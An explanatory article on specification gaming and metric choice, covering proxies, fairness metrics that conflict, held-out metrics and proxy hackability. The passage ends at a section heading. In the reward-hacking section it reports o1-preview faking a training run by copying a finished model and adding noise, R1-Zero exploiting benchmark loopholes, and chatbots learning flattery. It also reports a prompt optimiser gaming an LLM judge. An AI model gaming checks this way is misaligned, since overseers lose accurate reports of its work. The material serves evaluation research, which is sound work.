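# Detecting specification gaming through the choice of evaluation metrics

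## What a task metric measures and what it can miss

An evaluation metric is a number that summarises how well an AI system does something. Developers use metrics to compare systems, to decide which version to release and, very often, to train the system. A system trained on a metric can raise its score in a way nobody wanted, which is usually called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

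Anyone who measured only the height would have recorded a success. A second measurement, such as whether the red block rests on the blue one, would have exposed the trick. Detecting specification gaming depends largely on choosing these second measurements well.

### Accuracy on the clean set

Suppose a company wants a sentiment classifier, a program that labels a sentence "positive" or "negative". The company wants the labels to be correct and to stay the same when a name in the sentence changes. For instance, "I do not like Mary's favourite movie" should still be labelled negative if "Mary" is changed to "Maria" (example from Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*).

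*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term task metric for the main measure of how well a system does its job, usually a correctness score on a held-out test set. For the classifier, the task metric is accuracy, the share of test sentences it labels correctly, which measures the first wish. The test sentences come from the same distribution as the training sentences, but the developers keep them out of training. A standard, unaltered test set like this is called the clean set.

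Luz de Araujo and Roth further trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the training sentences of SST-2, a collection drawn from film reviews. On their clean set of 436 SST-2 sentences, the model got 400 right, an accuracy of 91.74%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a number as a sort of contract about aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. The contract is useful, but it covers only the average, so the 36 errors could all fall on one kind of sentence. It no longer holds if the distribution changes. It also doesn't cover the company's second wish, that the answer should not change with the name, because accuracy scores one sentence at a time and this wish is about pairs of sentences.

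### A second number, and why it cannot stand alone either

To measure the second wish, an evaluator swaps the name in a sentence to make one or more altered versions, then runs the classifier on the original and each altered version. The test case passes if the most probable label is the same for all of them, and the score is the share of cases that pass. The test needs no labeled data because it only compares the classifier's outputs with each other. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) calls this an invariance test and takes the idea from software engineering. Roth and colleagues would call the pass rate a specification metric, which measures another required property alongside the task metric.

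Ribeiro and colleagues tested five sentiment systems by swapping names in tweets about airlines. BERT, which had 92.7% accuracy on SST-2, changed its answer in 6.6% of the tests. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT with 94.8% accuracy, failed 2.4%. Microsoft's commercial service failed 2.4%, Amazon's 9.1% and Google's 15.1%. BERT's and RoBERTa's accuracy was measured on film reviews and their failures on tweets, so unfamiliar text may account for some of the failures. Still, no one would have predicted the failures from the accuracy figures.

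The effect persists in newer models, though it is harder to see. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, short biographical texts that differed only in the name and asked 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. The models answered "yes" for self-discipline about 6 percentage points less often when the name was typical of Black Americans than when it was typical of White Americans, and 18 of the 19 models showed a gap in that direction. Most gaps were smaller, and only 116 of 2,964 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Törnberg argues that the usual check, comparing a small sample of the model's labels with human ones, is unlikely to reveal such shifts. That seems right, because a shift of two or three points is too small to detect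 in a sample of a few hundred.

Accuracy alone is therefore not enough. But if the company overcorrects and judges its classifier only by name swaps, a program that answers "positive" to everything will get a perfect score, because changing a name never changes its output. On the 436 film-review sentences, 230 of which are positive, its accuracy would be 52.75%, slightly better than random guessing. A program that passes a test this way, without doing the task, is called a degenerate solution.

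Real training can produce this. In one experiment, Luz de Araujo and Roth further trained their accurate BERT classifier using only tests that compare outputs before and after a change to the sentence, with no correct labels. The resulting classifier labelled 95.18% of the clean set of film reviews negative, when the true share was 47.25%. On the labelled sentences of the test suite, it labelled 0.29% negative, when the true share was 43.42%. The classifier was useless because it gave almost all film reviews one answer and almost all test sentences another.

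### From requirement to specification

The company wanted fairness, but it measured how often the label stayed the same after a name swap because it could count that.

Roth and colleagues borrow the distinction between requirements and specifications from software engineering. A requirement is a property people want in the world, such as fairness or robustness (roughly, that a system keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data). A specification is a dataset or formula meant to assess that property. Requirements of this sort can't be observed directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, compare them to what social scientists call constructs, such as socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from things they can observe. Those observable things are proxies, and using any proxy means making assumptions about how it relates to the construct.

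Their clearest case comes from American healthcare. Hospitals wanted to offer extra support to the patients with the greatest care needs. Need is hard to measure, so many of the models that selected patients used the cost of care instead. But cost depends on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with the same past needs. Other researchers analysed one of these models and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. The model may have predicted costs well, but cost was the wrong proxy for need.

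The name swap carries assumptions too, and each of them can fail.

A test that swaps names and rewards unchanged scores assumes that names do not affect a sentence's meaning. This is usually true, but Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different scores. The test would reward a classifier for wrongly scoring them alike.

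An invariance test that compares only final labels can miss differences in the underlying scores. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested a sentiment model that scored text from −1 to +1 and did well on benchmarks. It gave "I hate Katy Perry" −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" −0.60. If every score below zero counts as negative, both sentences get the same label and the pair passes the test, despite the 0.50 difference. A company that ranks complaints by score would still rank the two differently.

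An audit that swaps only names can also miss unfairness triggered by other signals of race. Törnberg found that when a name signalled race, all 19 models rated the Black-named person as slightly more hireable. When dialect signalled it, with the same content written in African American Vernacular English, all 19 rated the writer as less hireable, by about 30 percentage points on average. A name-only audit of hiring judgements would have found no penalty for Black applicants in any of the models.

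Name swaps are still a reasonable test, but a pass is evidence only about name swaps. Concluding that a system is fair requires a separate argument.

The gap between a proxy and the requirement it stands for becomes more dangerous once an optimiser is applied to the proxy. An optimiser is any process that improves a system's score, such as training, picking the best of several versions, rewriting a prompt, or an AI agent's own search for a solution. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the specification, which a weaker algorithm would have missed. A proxy that was good enough may therefore stop being so when the optimiser improves.

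### Four faults that are easy to confuse

A system can score well and disappoint for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

The main objective may be wrong. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before, so the tool learned to favour similar résumés and marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The designers wanted to find strong candidates, but the objective they specified rewarded similarity to past hires. A clean set drawn from the same hiring records would not have helped, because it would have contained the same disparity.

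The objective may also be fine but leave out a property that matters, which is called underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues apply the word to a training process that can return many different systems with equally good results on held-out data. If the company trains the sentiment classifier twice, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights), both copies may reach 92% accuracy even though only one reacts to names. The company can't use accuracy to choose between them, so chance determines which one it ships. D'Amour and colleagues found differences of this kind in applications from medical imaging to language processing.

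In specification gaming, the optimiser meets the stated objective in an unintended way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed. For example, a boat in the racing game Coast Runners earned points for hitting green blocks along the track, and learned to go round in circles hitting the same ones. In the second, the rule is reasonable but the environment has loopholes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that, while being trained to walk, learned to hook its legs together and slide.

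Roth and colleagues introduced the term "specification overfitting" for cases where an optimised specification metric improves while the task metric or another specification metric gets worse. For example, a hate speech detector might improve on posts about one group but get worse on posts about another.

Gaming and overfitting overlap, and the classifier that gave almost everything the same label is a case of both, but they are established differently. An evaluator can show overfitting with two measurements, one that improved while the other got worse. Identifying gaming requires a judgement about what the designers intended, which can be difficult. AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol was also a solution nobody expected, yet it was admired. Krakovna and colleagues place such moves and the flipped Lego block on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to divide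 it. An evaluator who can show overfitting therefore has firmer evidence than one who can only say that a solution looks like cheating. But overfitting shows up only if someone took the second measurement, and the Lego arm had only one score, which was excellent.

### Intent, and the two meanings of "reward hacking"

None of the four faults requires intent, although words like "gaming" and "cheating" suggest it. Whether a classifier reacts to names can depend on the random seed. The classifier that called nearly every film review negative had no awareness of being tested; training adjusted its weights to improve the score, and a constant answer improved it. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handlers rewarded it with fish for bringing them trash. It stored the trash in a corner and tore off small pieces, which earned it more fish. The outcome is the same whether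 or not the dolphin knew what it was doing, and an evaluator can measure it without settling that question.

Many writers call specification gaming in learning systems "reward hacking", but the term covers two different phenomena. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates them. In the first, training reinforces behaviour that earns a high reward but that the developers would not have wanted to reward. For example, a chatbot may learn to flatter because the model of human preferences used in its training scored flattery too highly, even if the chatbot never cheated on a test. In the second, a model cheats on a task that someone has set it in words, with a success criterion available to it. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked models to make a training script run faster without changing what it did. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a script that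 copied a finished model and added random noise to its weights to simulate training.

Cheating on visible tests and faulty training rewards often occur together, since rewarding a model for passing visible tests also rewards it for cheating on them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) provides some evidence of a link, citing a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. This evidence covers only one family of models under one test protocol. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* also points to models that learned to cheat from documents about reward hacking, with no faulty reward involved. So an evaluator who catches a model cheating on a visible test cannot yet conclude that its training reward caused the cheating.

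### The pattern to look for

In all these cases, an evaluator can look for a score that rises under optimisation while an independent measure falls. Luz de Araujo and Roth found a clear example with the sentiment classifier, which they tested on film reviews and on a large suite of behavioural tests covering features such as name swaps, typos and negation. The BERT classifier initially got 400 of 436 film-review sentences right (91.74%), and their published figures imply that it passed about 61% of the suite. They then trained it further on examples from the suite alone. Its pass rate on fresh test cases of the same kinds rose to nearly 100%, but it now got only 359 of the film-review sentences right (82.34%).

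Forty-one extra errors are too many to be due to chance on a set of that size, but the cause is less certain. The suite consists largely of airline tweets and sentences generated from templates, so the classifier may have learned shortcuts that pass the tests, or it may have become worse at film reviews because it was no longer training on them. When the researchers trained on suite examples and film reviews together, the pass rate was about 97% and the classifier got 398 film-review sentences right, two fewer than at the start, so it is possible to raise a specification metric with almost no loss of accuracy.

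The fall to 359 was informative because accuracy on film reviews played no part in the second round of training or in the choice of settings, which Luz de Araujo and Roth based on performance on the suite. A measure used only to check the result is called a held-out metric. If they had also picked the version with the best film-review score, they would have been optimising both numbers, and steady accuracy would have been much weaker evidence that the training had done no harm.

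## Choosing the task metric and the specification metrics

The sentiment classifier had a sound task metric, which showed the harm from training on the test suite. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, the fault was in the main metrics, which did not show the harm.

Engineers at Bing evaluate changes with A/B tests, in which they randomly split users into two groups, give one group the changed version and compare the results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes a test in which a bug gave one group very poor search results. Bing's executives had two long-term goals, a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search. The bug appeared to advance both goals, as distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

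People who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again, which added queries. The ads also became more relevant compared with the bad results, so people clicked on more of them. An optimiser set to raise queries or revenue could have produced the same gains by making the results worse, although nobody was gaming the metrics in this case. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers.

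### The number that would have shown the harm

To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues take the query count apart. The number of distinct queries in a month is a product of three quantities:

*users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session*

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The designers of an A/B test fix the number of users when they split them into groups, so a rise in queries must come from more sessions per user or more queries per session. More queries per session suggests that people need more attempts to find an answer. A drop in queries per session is an improvement only if users still complete their tasks, since they may instead be giving up. More sessions per user suggests that people liked what they got and came back, so Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key component of the criterion by which Bing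 judges experiments.

They base their case for sessions per user on reasoning about how people behave. For the buggy test itself, they report only queries and revenue, not sessions per user. A better metric can also be harder to use. For several of Bing's key metrics, for example, running an experiment longer did not narrow the margin of error.

A second metric is useful only if the failure would move it differently from the first. At Bing, queries and revenue both go up when a search fails, so an evaluator who had checked one against the other would have found that they agreed and become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

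Revenue can still be useful alongside other metrics. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a later book on such experiments, describe another change at Bing that raised revenue dramatically. The evidence that this change was a real success was that the user-experience metrics did not get significantly worse. Microsoft's teams also use what Dmitriev and colleagues (2017), in *A dirty dozen*, call guardrail metrics, such as page load time on Bing. A team doesn't want to harm these metrics much when it releases a new feature, though they don't show whether the feature has succeeded. A specification metric can serve as a guardrail for an AI system.

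### Building a specification metric

After choosing the task metric, an evaluator has to find a way to measure each further requirement. Roth and colleagues surveyed 74 papers that do this for robustness, fairness or particular capabilities such as handling negation. They distinguish two approaches.

An example-based specification is a set of test cases that exercise the property, on which the evaluator computes an ordinary score such as accuracy. The survey found 53 papers that used one. The test cases came from five kinds of source, and some papers used more than one:

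| Where the test cases come from | An example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Alterations of existing cases | Changes to an image that people can't see but that flip the classifier's answer | 32 |
| Selection from existing data | Training on the smallest graphs in a collection and testing on the largest | 12 |
| Templates or rules | A program that generates theorems | 9 |
| Human writers | Crowdworkers' sentences that reflect or violate stereotypes (the CrowS-Pairs dataset) | 6 |
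| A model | Question-and-answer pairs written by a language model | 5 |

Altered cases are easy to make, which may explain their popularity, but like the name swaps, they work only if we know how the alteration affects the right answer. Selected cases are real data, so they can cover only what someone has already collected. Model-written cases may not resemble what people would write. Gan and Ng trained a system to paraphrase questions and used the paraphrases to test and improve question-answering programs. Roth and colleagues criticise them for not discussing whether the gains would carry over to real questions.

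Human test writers can target a specific weakness, but they won't cover weaknesses that nobody thought of. For example, HateCheck, a suite of tests for hate speech detectors, covers 29 functions, such as recognising a slur used as an attack or a post that quotes hate speech only to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues, who built the suite, warn that good results show only that a detector lacks the particular weaknesses it tests for.

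A metric-based specification needs no new test cases. The evaluator computes a different number on the existing ones, such as the average size of the change needed to fool an image classifier. Most fairness metrics work this way, comparing a statistic, such as the share of people a system accepts, between demographic groups. But any gap in the test data also affects the metric. If the clean set contains only twelve people from some group, a comparison involving that group will be mostly noise.

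### Three uses of the same number

What a good score is worth depends on what the developers did with the metric beforehand.

They may have used it only for comparison. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, listed the failures that their name swaps exposed but did not propose training on them.

A model's developers may have optimised the metric directly, either by including it in the training objective or by training on examples from the same pool as the test cases. The FIFA method, for example, trains a classifier on a combined measure of accuracy and fairness. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT on examples from their behavioural test suite. Adding examples that match the test to a model's prompt also counts as direct optimisation, even though this involves no retraining.

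Or they may have optimised it indirectly, by improving something they believe is related. For example, Jakubovitz and Giryes wanted image classifiers that are harder to fool, so they added a training penalty on how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. They then measured how large a change an attacker would need to fool the classifier.

Of the 62 papers in the survey that tried to improve a specification metric, 26 used only direct methods, 27 only indirect ones and nine used both.

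A high score after direct optimisation is weak evidence for the property itself, because the system may have learned only to pass the test. A high score after indirect optimisation is better evidence, provided that the developers didn't try twenty penalties and keep the one with the best score. Roth and colleagues count a paper as "no optimization" when nothing in the training is aimed at the metric, even if the results show which of several systems does best on it. But if a company then picks the system with the best score, it is optimising for the metric. The effect is weak with three candidates, but with three thousand the company could end up with a system that passes the test by luck or by a trick.

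The people who make these tests disagree about whether developers should train on them. Nangia and colleagues ask developers to use CrowS-Pairs only to measure bias, not to remove it, because removing bias in a way that generalises is hard and may take larger datasets. Röttger and colleagues suggest that developers write new training cases resembling the HateCheck tests their detector failed, though they warn that these additions might introduce other biases. Kirk and colleagues made two datasets of hateful posts containing emoji, one for training and one for testing, which prevents a detector from memorising the test but doesn't help with forms of hate that both datasets leave out.

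### What each evaluation scheme can reveal

Suppose the company from the first section trains its sentiment classifier on name swaps, and the pass rate rises from 93% to 99%. Whether anyone notices a side effect depends on what else the company measures. Roth and colleagues sort the possible choices of metrics into four schemes.

Roth and colleagues call it "no overfitting analysis" when the company reports only the pass rate, with or without overall accuracy. Including overall accuracy can expose degenerate solutions, but it doesn't reveal damage to other properties, such as the handling of typos, or damage that the average hides. If the classifier becomes 1 point more accurate on 95% of reviews and 19 points less accurate on the remaining 5%, its overall accuracy doesn't change.

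Cross-specification analysis means reporting at least two specification metrics, which can measure the same requirement or different ones. The company might measure one requirement in two ways by varying the writer's dialect as well as the names, to find out whether the classifier treats people more equally or has only stopped reacting to names. It might also test a different requirement, such as handling negation, which would show whether the classifier became stable by ignoring more of each sentence. Cross-specification analysis can't show which reviews the classifier now gets wrong, and without a task metric it may also miss a degenerate solution.

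In task performance analysis, the company looks more closely at accuracy. It can compute accuracy separately for different groups of reviews and report the lowest result, called the worst-group accuracy. It can also measure accuracy on more test sets for the same task. This analysis would now reveal the 19-point loss if the affected reviews form one of the groups, but it would not reveal a new sensitivity to typos if the reviews contain few of them.

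A comprehensive overfitting analysis combines cross-specification and task performance analysis. It is the best of the four, but it still can't reveal harm to a property that no one measured, or a proxy that was wrong from the start. The hospitals that used the cost of care as a proxy for patients' needs could have broken their results down by every group and added five more metrics, but if all of those metrics came from cost records, the results still wouldn't have shown the unmet need. The scheme also doesn't cover whether the developers used the same metrics to choose the system, which matters as much as the number of metrics.

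### How often researchers check

To find out what researchers do in practice, Roth and colleagues searched a computer science bibliography for papers from the main conferences and journals, using terms such as "test suite", "improve robustness" and "evaluate fairness". They found 1,172 papers published from 2018 to mid-2023 and judged 442 relevant from their abstracts. They then took the five most cited papers per year in each of three areas (language, vision and everything else) and dropped five that didn't fit, which left 74.

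Of the 62 papers that tried to improve a specification metric, six did not report the task metric and 16 had no overfitting analysis. Across all 74 papers, 26 had no such analysis, 42 had a cross-specification analysis, four had a task performance analysis and two had a comprehensive one. Ten of those 26 only measured a property without trying to improve it, so there were no side effects to look for. The other 16 are more worrying because they reported an improvement but gave readers little way to know what it had made worse.

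Advice on how to use the metrics was rarer, and 59 papers gave none. Of the other 15, some said only that the metric should supplement standard evaluation, some left its interpretation to experts, and some suggested using it to find bugs. One gave concrete advice on how to use its metric to build a better system.

The survey covers highly cited papers and stops in July 2023, so it describes influential work from before most of today's AI agents existed. Taking five papers per year from each area also gives the smaller fields extra weight, since areas outside language and vision made up only 12% of the relevant papers. The counts reflect what researchers reported, so a method may do no harm even if its paper has no overfitting analysis.

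### Fairness metrics that can't all be satisfied

The paper with the concrete advice is about fairness in medicine. Adding more metrics is a problem there because some of them conflict mathematically, so no system can do well on all of them.

In an invented example, a model estimates the risk of a heart attack or stroke for each patient in two groups of 1,000, and doctors treat everyone whose estimated risk is above 7.5%. The model gives only two scores, 30% and 5%, and both are exactly right in each group. For example, 30% of the patients with a score of 30% would have a heart attack or stroke if untreated.

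| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a score of 30% (treated) | 600 | 200 |
| Patients with a score of 5% (not treated) | 400 | 800 |
| Patients who would have an event if untreated | 200 | 100 |
| Share of these whom doctors treat (true positive rate) | 90% | 60% |
| Patients who would have no event | 800 | 900 |
| Share of these whom doctors treat (false positive rate) | 52.5% | 15.6% |
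| Share of treated patients who would have an event | 30% | 30% |

This model is fair by two common criteria. It is calibrated in each group, so its scores match the real risks. It also has predictive parity, meaning that the share of treated patients who would have had an event is the same in both groups.

It is unfair by two other criteria. Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, but both differ widely. Demographic parity requires doctors to treat the same share of each group, but they treat 60% of group A and 20% of group B.

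The disagreement arises because more people in group A are at high risk. Suppose a developer wants to raise group B's true positive rate to 90%. Doctors already treat all of group B's high-risk patients, so they would have to treat 600 of the patients with a 5% risk to reach 30 more who would have an event. The false positive rate in group B would then rise to 79%, well above group A's.

A short formula shows why better engineering won't remove the conflict. Among treated patients, the odds of an event equal

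*(true positive rate ÷ false positive rate) × the odds of an event in the whole group*

If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different underlying risks, the left side must differ between them, so predictive parity fails except in special cases, such as a model that makes no false positive errors. Roth and colleagues cite a related proof about calibration by Kleinberg and colleagues, and observe that the conflict reflects different ideas of fairness.

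An evaluator therefore has to choose, and any choice will be open to objection. Calibration is a good choice when the decision is about a person's own benefit. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives the example of diabetes screening, where risk differs between ethnic groups. If a model can't use race and ethnicity, its scores no longer match the real risks, even though it may look fairer. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would get one expected to do them more harm than good.

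### Testing fairness metrics against patients' benefit

Researchers can study what happens to patients when a model is trained to satisfy a given metric, rather than settle the choice by argument. *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2018) describes an early model of this kind, which predicts heart attack and stroke risk and was trained to make similar errors across groups. The training improved a fairness metric. Among patients who went on to have an event, the distance between the risk scores of men and women fell from 0.0167 to 0.0059, according to *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, but nobody yet knew whether this change was good for the patients.

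Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, set out to measure that. They used American insurance records of people aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and had never taken statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs. Their models predicted each person's risk of a heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease within ten years. Clinical guidelines base statin recommendations on such predictions, with intermediate risk starting at 7.5% and high risk at 20%.

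As the measure of success they used net benefit, which counts the events that treatment prevents and subtracts the harm of treatment. They assumed that statins cut everyone's risk by the same fraction, 27.5%. For someone with a risk of 7.5%, that is a reduction of about 2.1 percentage points. A doctor who considers treatment just worthwhile at 7.5% must therefore regard the drug's harms as equivalent to about 2.1 points of risk. With these assumptions, their formula simplifies to

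*net benefit per patient = 0.275 × share of patients treated × (event rate among the treated − threshold)*

where the event rate is the one without treatment. In the invented example, treating the 200 high-risk patients in group B is worth 0.275 × 200 × (0.30 − 0.075), or about 12.4 prevented events. Treating 600 more patients with a 5% risk, to match group A's true positive rate, is worth 0.275 × 600 × (0.05 − 0.075), or about −4.1. Group B would lose a third of its benefit to a measure meant to make its treatment fairer.

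Pfohl and colleagues then tested whether this happens with real data. In one experiment they compared ordinary training on all patients with several alternatives: training a separate model for each group, penalising differences in performance between groups, and optimising for the group with the worst performance. In every group, the model from ordinary training usually ranked patients by risk at least as well as the alternatives did. Some alternatives gave slightly more net benefit in some groups, because their scores happened to be better calibrated near the treatment threshold. Once they adjusted the thresholds to correct for poor calibration, no alternative beat ordinary training in any group.

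In another experiment, the researchers gradually increased a penalty for violating equalised odds. The gaps in true and false positive rates between groups shrank towards zero, so the specification metric improved as intended, but the models became steadily worse at ranking patients in every group. Under heavy penalties, the scores clustered around the average risk, making them too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. Net benefit clearly fell in every racial and ethnic group, including those the penalty might have been expected to help.

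This is specification overfitting, and an evaluator who had looked only at equalised odds would have recorded steady progress. But small penalties did little or no harm, and they improved calibration because the ordinary model had been overestimating risk. So the result doesn't show that fairness penalties always do harm.

Most of the lost benefit came from the distorted scores. Adjusting the thresholds recovered much of it, but the differences in error rates then returned and were at least as large as with ordinary training.

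Pfohl and colleagues therefore advise developers to leave fairness terms out of the training objective. Developers should look for the model that predicts best and is well calibrated in each group, and set the treatment threshold by weighing the treatment's benefits and harms. If the scores are miscalibrated for a group, developers should correct the scores or the threshold for that group. Pfohl and colleagues recommend this in addition to transparent reporting and involving patients in decisions.

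The advice assumes that the records are equally accurate for all groups. If doctors miss more heart attacks in one group, a model can look calibrated while it underestimates that group's risk, much as the cost of care understated the needs of Black patients. The advice also assumes that anyone above the threshold can get treatment, which is reasonable for statins but not for a clinic with fifty places. The net benefit was calculated from an assumed drug effect, since no one followed patients whom these models had selected. A model can also be well calibrated for a group and still predict poorly within it, for instance by giving everyone the group's average risk.

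Still, unlike most of the surveyed papers, the study uses a task metric tied to what patients gain, computes it separately for each group, and reports it alongside the fairness metric that the training was meant to improve. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) similarly recommends that auditors use fairness metrics only where they can relate those metrics to the effects of the treatment that the model guides.

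### When a metric becomes a legal target

Under the EU's AI Act, the choice of metric can have legal force. The Act uses broad terms such as robustness, and standards bodies translate them into technical specifications called harmonised standards. High-risk systems that conform to a published standard are presumed to comply with the law, though only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", as the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* puts it. Roth and colleagues find that this assumes a suitable metric exists for every requirement, and that adapting a system to meet a specification won't harm its overall performance. The heavily penalised heart disease models are a counterexample to the second assumption. The risk is mostly in the future, because most of the standards are still in development. According to European Parliament Research's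 *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far completed one harmonised standard, on quality management. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes the resulting presumption as one of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management, so it doesn't extend to accuracy or robustness. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready.

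## Holding some metrics out of the optimisation

A company that must meet a published standard will probably train its system on whatever the standard measures. To find out whether the system has learned the task or only the test, the company needs a measurement that the training could not influence.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system that looked for defects and explained its findings. A language model judged the explanations, and an optimiser rewrote the system's prompt to raise the judge's score. One rewrite copied vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision, the share of reported defects that were real, did not change, but anyone who saw only the judge's score would have thought the system had improved greatly.

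### The signal and the gap

The clearest sign of trouble is a step of optimisation after which the two measurements move in opposite directions:

*proxy(t + 1) > proxy(t), while independent(t + 1) < independent(t)*

Here *t* counts steps of any kind, such as training updates or prompt rewrites.

Wahi gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A system answers a question by writing several candidates and returning the one that a scorer rates highest, a method known as best-of-n. Only five different answers are possible. The scorer rates three of them about right, but it badly overrates two rare, poor ones. The rarest turns up once in 200 attempts and has a true quality of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the scorer gives it a perfect 1. Wahi's figures imply these averages:

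| Candidates per question | Proxy score | True quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Selection helps with up to eight candidates because it mostly replaces common bad answers with good ones. With more candidates, the overrated answers appear more often, and the scorer picks one nearly every time. The proxy score rises with each row of the table.

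The last column is the proxy score minus the true quality, which makes sense only because Wahi put both on the same scale. Suppose a judge gives a system 8.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the system's accuracy is 71%. Multiplying the rating by ten gives a gap of 11 points. Stretching the scale so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 100 turns the rating into 80 and gives a gap of 9. The system is the same in both cases, so a gap of 11 on one benchmark can't be compared with a gap of 9 on another.

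A judge may also overrate every answer by the same amount. If it adds ten points to each, the gap is ten before optimisation and stays at ten, and the judge still ranks all answers correctly. Wahi therefore suggests subtracting the gap's starting value, which leaves only the change since optimisation began. This removes a constant bonus but doesn't correct a stretched scale. If the judge's scores spread out twice as much as true quality does, the gap will widen even when every improvement is real. An evaluator should therefore report both scores as well as the gap.

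The signal can also fail to appear. Precision stayed flat under the prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary. There may also be no fall to observe if a system was already exploiting the scorer before the first measurement. Quality does not always rise before it falls, either. Wahi repeats the calculation with a scorer that overrates the most common answer, a worthless one, and quality drops from the start, so stopping early would not have helped.

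### Which proxies can be gamed

It would be useful to know in advance that a proxy is safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by calling a proxy hackable if there are two ways of behaving where the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true objective. An optimiser that moved from the second to the first would improve its proxy score while doing worse on the true objective. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

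In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the latter.

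Small differences in value can matter. If the three rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the owner rewards each with 1, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy becomes hackable, because the robot scores 2 for the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) and only 1 for the kitchen.

Even the safe case depends on the robot making definite choices. In the example where all rooms have equal value and the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, suppose one robot always cleans the attic and nothing else. It scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, so it scores 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, although the second is worth more. Skalse and colleagues prove that once a system may act at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behaviours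 exactly as the true objective does, or either the proxy or the true objective gives every behaviour the same value. Considering only behaviours that already score well doesn't remove the problem.

Almost every proxy is hackable by this standard, so hackability is a poor reason to reject one. A proxy counts as hackable if a harmful step exists, even though a given optimiser may never take it. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is conservative.

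*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more forgiving definition, which uses the system before optimisation as the baseline. A proxy must first correlate with the true objective in that system's behaviour, as average speed correlates with short commutes in ordinary traffic. It is then hackable if the system that scores best on it does worse on the true objective than the original system did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and calls it less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. In Wahi's example, choosing among 1,000 candidates lowers quality from 0.31 to 0.10, so the scorer is hackable by both definitions. But a developer who stopped at 50 candidates would get a quality of 0.40, which is better than the original but much worse than the 0.68 available at eight. An evaluator who compared the system only with its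 starting point would miss that loss, so evaluators need to measure the independent score during optimisation as well as at the end.

### Leaving part of a test suite out

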